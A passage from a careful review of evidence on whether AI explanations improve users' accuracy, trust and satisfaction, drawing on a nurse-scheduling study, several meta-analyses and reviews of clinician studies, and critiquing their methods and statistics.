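| Shift preferences met | 72.4% | 88.1% |
| Error rate in schedules | 18.3% | 4.8% |
| Share of night shifts worked by novices | 42.1% | 27.4% |
| Hours spent on scheduling per month | 32 | 6 |

Of the 156 nurses, 82 viewed the explanations at least once per scheduling cycle, which Shia and colleagues define as regular viewing. Nurses who viewed them more often were more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.456. In a survey, 122 nurses said the explanations helped them understand their shifts, and 111 said the explanations increased trust.

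The rise in satisfaction is large, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of it came from the explanations, because everything else in the table changed at the same time. Novices made up 27% of the nurses but had been working 42% of the night shifts. A novice whose share of nights fell to a fair level would probably have been happier even without an explanation. The hospital also gave every nurse an hour of training and set up an oversight committee that included an elected nurse.

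Some of the before-and-after ratings are hard to interpret. Trust in the AI's recommendations rose from 2.8 to 4.1, but managers were still making the schedules by hand in the first period, so the 2.8 presumably reflects what nurses expected of AI, or their opinion of something else.

The correlation is more direct evidence about the explanations, since it compares nurses who all had the new tool. But nobody assigned nurses to view the explanations. Nurses who liked the new schedule may have been more curious about it, and those comfortable with software may have explored more screens and enjoyed the tool more. Shia and colleagues acknowledge that satisfaction could lead nurses to view the explanations, and that they did not test whether nurses understood what they saw.

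Even if the link were fully causal, it would explain only about a quarter of the 1.2-point rise in satisfaction. In a rough calculation that divides nurses into regular viewers and everyone else, a correlation of 0.456 corresponds to viewers being about 0.55 points more satisfied. About half of the nurses were viewers, so this would raise the overall average by about 0.29 points.

Shia and colleagues argue that sustained adoption would have been unlikely without the explanations. But at least 66 of the 148 nurses who had adopted the tool by the third month did not regularly view the explanations, which is evidence against a strong version of this claim. These nurses may have valued the fairer shifts, or had little choice because the hospital used the schedule for everyone.

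Explanations could also have helped nurses who never opened the page themselves, because their manager had to give reasons. In an interview, a nursing manager reported fewer complaints about unfair schedules and described showing the SHAP explanation to anyone who questioned an assignment. But fairer schedules would also have led to fewer complaints. Explaining an assignment does not change it, and 11 of the 24 nurses interviewed described remaining tension when the tool overrode their preferences.

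### Wanting, opening and benefiting

The nurse study, the CORONET study and the planners' survey each measured a different part of what people loosely call demand for explanations. The signature-forgery experiment by Hamm and colleagues is a useful comparison because its participants chose whether to use the slider.

| | Wanted explanations | Opened or used them | Rated the tool more useful or satisfying because of them |
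|---|---|---|---|
| Heider and colleagues, planners | 6 or 8 of 11 would not trust a schedule without them | Tool not yet in use | Not tested |
| Wysocki and colleagues, CORONET | 20 of 23 | Everyone saw them | No significant change |
| Shia and colleagues, nurses | Not reported | 82 of 156 regularly | Not tested |
| Hamm and colleagues, signatures | Not reported | 40 of 67 used the slider at least five times | Slightly higher, within chance |

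People can want explanations but seldom open them. One of the aerospace managers called tutorials nice to have but said that, in their experience, people rarely used them. Among the nurses, 122 said the explanations helped them understand their shifts, so at least 40 of those 122 were not regular viewers. They may have looked once and learned enough, heard the reason from a manager, or been expressing general approval of a hospital that was willing to explain itself.

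Explanations can be valuable even if few people open them. A patient who never requests their medical records may still object if the hospital refuses to release them. Explanations at work could reassure staff in a similar way, especially about decisions on their own shifts. If so, counting views would understate their value. Researchers could test this by comparing satisfaction between staff who have access to explanations and staff who don't, whether or not those with access open them.

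A wish for explanations can also affect how people rate a tool that lacks them. In the CORONET study, participants who most wanted to know the contributing factors tended to find the score alone less helpful for making safe decisions (a correlation of −0.65). But adding the SHAP chart and the plot of past patients did not raise the average rating, perhaps because participants wanted other explanations. More of them had asked for the AI's uncertainty, which CORONET did not provide, than for its contributing factors.

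The Taiwanese hospital could have distinguished between these possibilities when it introduced the scheduler by giving every nurse the same kind of schedule but only a random half access to the explanation page. Comparing the two halves would have shown the effect of having access, including for nurses who seldom looked at the page. Logging who opened it and asking a few questions about what it meant would have shown whether any benefit depended on reading and understanding it. Managers might still have passed explanations on to nurses without access, which would have made the measured benefit smaller than the true one.

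## What reviews of many studies find

Experiments on AI explanations are mostly small, and their results conflict. Reviews can combine them by counting how many found a benefit or by pooling their results into an average effect (a meta-analysis). The largest recent meta-analysis of accuracy found that adding explanations to an AI's advice made people slightly more accurate, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. None of the three meta-analyses discussed here pooled ratings of usefulness, so the evidence on users' opinions comes from a meta-analysis of trust and from reviews that mostly count results.

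### Accuracy with and without explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies that scored decisions as right or wrong, drawn from 27 articles. Haag left out experiments in which the same people tried several versions of a tool, because practice with one version can affect results with the next.

| Comparison | People | Standardized difference in accuracy | 95% interval | Variation not due to chance |
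|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI and no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| Explained AI and unexplained AI | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

If accuracy follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person using AI with explanations is more accurate than one using AI without them about 53% of the time. A person using AI with explanations is more accurate than one working without AI about 64% of the time. Most of the benefit of explained AI therefore seems to come from the AI's advice.

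The earlier *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles, some of which are also in Haag's set. It found almost the same average difference between explained and unexplained AI, 0.07, but with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The later studies have mainly made the estimate more precise. Many of the tasks in the earlier set, such as judging beer reviews or identifying dog breeds, were unlike the participants' own jobs.

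Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning how much flaws in its design or reporting could have distorted the result. The effect averaged 0.05 (interval −0.04 to 0.14) in the 17 low-risk studies and 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) in the four high-risk ones. Without those four, the overall effect falls to 0.07, and its interval just includes zero.

One warning sign was the exclusion of more than 10% of participants from the analysis. The signature-forgery and Siemens experiments both exceeded that limit, though the Siemens gain remained when the researchers included all participants.

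Senoner and colleagues found that heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by between 0.43 and 1.02 standard deviations, far above the average effect in Haag's meta-analysis. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect of explanations ranges from about −0.3 to 0.5 across most of the tasks and tools in the meta-analysis. The gains for radiologists and non-experts would be near the top of that range, and those for the Siemens workers well above it.

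Much of this spread comes from a few unusual results. When Haag removed the five most extreme of 68 comparisons, the average hardly changed, at 0.10, but the share of variation not due to chance fell from 50% to 15%. Explanations may therefore have a small, similar effect on most tasks and a large effect on a few, which could include inspecting circuit boards with a reference image at hand.

The type of explanation did not account for the differences. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attribution (which includes heatmaps and SHAP), 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these averages did not differ reliably. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type. The results are consistent with this, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

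### Trust, reliance and usefulness

The evidence on trust is harder to interpret. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust (interval 0.17 to 0.22). Explainability would account for about 4% of the variation in trust. The published spread between studies implies that the true correlation ranges from roughly 0 to 0.4, depending on the setting.

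Atf and Lewis conclude that explainability increases trust, but only modestly. However, a correlation between trust and "explainability" can refer to finding the AI's reasoning clear or to receiving an explanation. In the signature-forgery experiment, the correlation was about 0.36 for finding the reasoning clear and close to zero for receiving the explanation. Only the correlation with receiving an explanation shows what happens when a firm adds explanations to a tool. A meta-analysis could use either figure, and the single average of 0.20 does not distinguish between them.

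Atf and Lewis report that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust through qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, so it is also unclear how some of the studies produced a correlation.

Reinhard and colleagues reviewed 107 experiments using a four-stage framework that separates users' perceptions from their actions and results. They did not calculate averages. Explanations often raised trust, but sometimes had no effect or lowered it, especially when the AI's accuracy was low or moderate. In most experiments on reliance, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's advice. Results for task performance were contradictory. Some researchers credited explanations with better understanding and more appropriate reliance, while others found no gain or a loss, which they blamed on information overload or on people looking to confirm what they already thought.

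The review offers little evidence about usefulness. Reinhard and colleagues put it in a broad category called "utility", together with ease of use, satisfaction, the AI's perceived competence and the perceived quality of its predictions. They list studies that measured these things but do not tally the results. A combined tally would not have settled whether explainability raises perceived usefulness, because people can be more satisfied with a tool without expecting it to improve their work.

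Few of the experiments used a working AI system. Many used mock-ups or written scenarios so that researchers could control how often the AI was right. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of an explanation, but it means participants rated the usefulness of a tool they had never depended on.

### What reviews of clinicians count

In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical tools and found that the typical sample had fewer than 25 clinicians. They conclude that explanations generally increase trust and diagnostic confidence, but often add mental effort and don't match how clinicians reason.

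Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, included only studies with at least 30 clinicians. This left 45 studies, 19 of which examined explanations. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, set no minimum and found ten studies on trust. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers only medical images. The table shows how often each review counted a favourable result.

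| Review | Outcome | Favourable results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | Performance | 5 of 13 | 38% |
| Jackson and colleagues | Trust and related attitudes | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Trust | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* | Decisions | 23 of 34 | 68% |
| *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* | Trust or confidence | 24 of 33 | 73% |

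The review that required larger samples has the lowest shares. This might be because small studies are more likely to overestimate effects, but the reviews also differ in the tasks they cover and how they define success.

Of the other eight performance results in Jackson and colleagues' review, six showed no effect and two showed that explanations made performance worse. Of the ten studies that measured attitudes, four found an increase, three found no effect and three found a decrease. The abstract nevertheless states that explainable AI increased clinicians' trust, which overstates these results. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the AI's advice when it was wrong.

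*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that 28 of the 57 studies that measured trust found more trust, confidence or willingness to adopt the system. This figure covers AI systems in general, so it does not show that people trust AI more when it explains itself. The review's 53 studies of explanations and uncertainty displays are more relevant. In 38 of them, explanations or confidence scores improved interpretability and diagnostic accuracy, and 22 showed that the format mattered, with some formats adding mental effort or encouraging overreliance. These counts add up to 60, so at least seven studies are in both groups, and a single study could count both for and against explanations.

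### Why counting favourable studies misleads

Counting studies by their findings ignores how large each study was. Of the ten studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, one had 223 physicians and another had two. The review counted both as finding no effect on trust, although a study of two physicians would have been very unlikely to detect one.

Studies this small will usually miss a real benefit. Suppose ten hospitals each compare 12 clinicians who see explanations with 12 who don't, and explanations raise trust by 0.3 standard deviations at every hospital. Each study has about an 11% chance of finding a statistically significant gain, so a reviewer would probably count one success and nine failures and conclude that explanations seldom work. Pooling the ten studies would raise the chance of detecting the gain to about 64%.

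The one significant result would also overstate the effect, because in a study of that size a difference must reach about 0.85 standard deviations to be statistically significant, nearly three times the true effect. If the hospitals that found no significant difference never published, readers would see only the exaggerated result.

Statistical checks give some reassurance that journals aren't mostly publishing favourable results. If they were, small studies would tend to report larger effects than big ones. Haag looked for this pattern, as did Atf and Lewis, and neither review found a clear sign of it. However, the check can easily miss researchers who measure several outcomes and emphasize the one that improved. If explanations had no effect, a study measuring five unrelated outcomes would still have about a one-in-eight chance of finding a significant improvement in at least one.

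Counts also depend on what a reviewer treats as success. Jackson and colleagues found three decreases in trust, two of which occurred when the AI explained wrong advice. Those clinicians were right to be suspicious, but a reviewer who counts increases in trust would record both results as failures. Similarly, if the reviewer counts reliance, a study in which clinicians accepted more advice is a success, even if some of that advice was wrong.

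The most serious problem is comparing explained AI with no AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts as favourable a study in which the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians used AI with explanations. That rise includes any improvement due to the AI's diagnosis alone. In the circuit-board experiment with non-experts, the same comparison would have shown a gain of 15 points, of which only 6 came from adding the heatmap to the score.

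The two comparisons are easy to confuse in Schemmer and colleagues' abstract, which reports a positive effect of explainable AI on performance and, two sentences later, no effect of explanations compared with the AI's predictions alone. Both statements are correct, but only the second helps a hospital that already has an AI tool decide whether to pay for explanations.

Studies of trust can have a similar flaw when they ask people only about a tool that explains its results. Two of the five favourable studies in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review appear to do this. In one, about 70% of pathology specialists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. In the other, a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found the AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. Neither study shows how much participants would have trusted the tool without explanations.

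A meta-analysis avoids some of these problems because it gives more weight to precise studies and can treat the two comparisons separately. It is still limited to what the original researchers measured. Haag's average, for example, covers accuracy but not speed, mental effort or how useful people found the tool. Some of the "unexplained" tools in that comparison also showed a confidence score, which some researchers would count as an explanation.

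The reviews also mostly cover older kinds of AI. Only three of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues used large language models, and Atf and Lewis focused on systems that don't generate text, so the averages may not apply to the written explanations that current models produce.

### Ratings and performance in the same study

A study has to measure both ratings and performance to show whether one tracks the other. Reinhard and colleagues found that only a small portion of researchers measured outcomes such as task performance, so only a minority of the 107 experiments they reviewed must have measured both.

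Of the 45 studies of clinicians that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured performance and 20 measured attitudes, so at least eight measured both. Every study measured performance, attitudes or clinicians' actions, but only five measured all three. Seven measured how useful or good clinicians thought the AI was.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found the same imbalance. Of its 57 studies on trust, 41 used clinicians' own reports and 17 observed their behavior, with some doing both. Only six measured whether trust matched the AI's reliability. The review concludes that these studies can't establish how far stated trust differs from actual reliance, or in which direction.

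Two individual results suggest that the perceived usefulness of explanations may not match their effect on performance. In the study of 223 physicians by Gaube and colleagues (2023), marking the relevant area on chest X-rays made little or no difference to trust or perceived usefulness. Yet it improved the diagnoses of physicians without specialist training in radiology (p = 0.042), though not reliably those of radiologists. Similarly, in the Siemens study, heatmaps improved accuracy but barely changed usefulness ratings. Jackson and colleagues also describe a study in which experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. Neither result shows how common such mismatches are, and in the foetal-age study, clinicians who rated explanations as more helpful did improve more.

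Reviews offer less evidence about factory staff. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) covers 63 journal articles on AI that predicts when equipment will need repair, in manufacturing, energy and transport. Its abstract gives no measured effect on maintenance staff, such as fewer unnecessary repairs, and no count of articles that tested for one. The reviewers grouped the articles by theme and concluded that such systems should suit how maintenance staff work and think. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't show that explanations help staff make better repair decisions or find the tools more useful.
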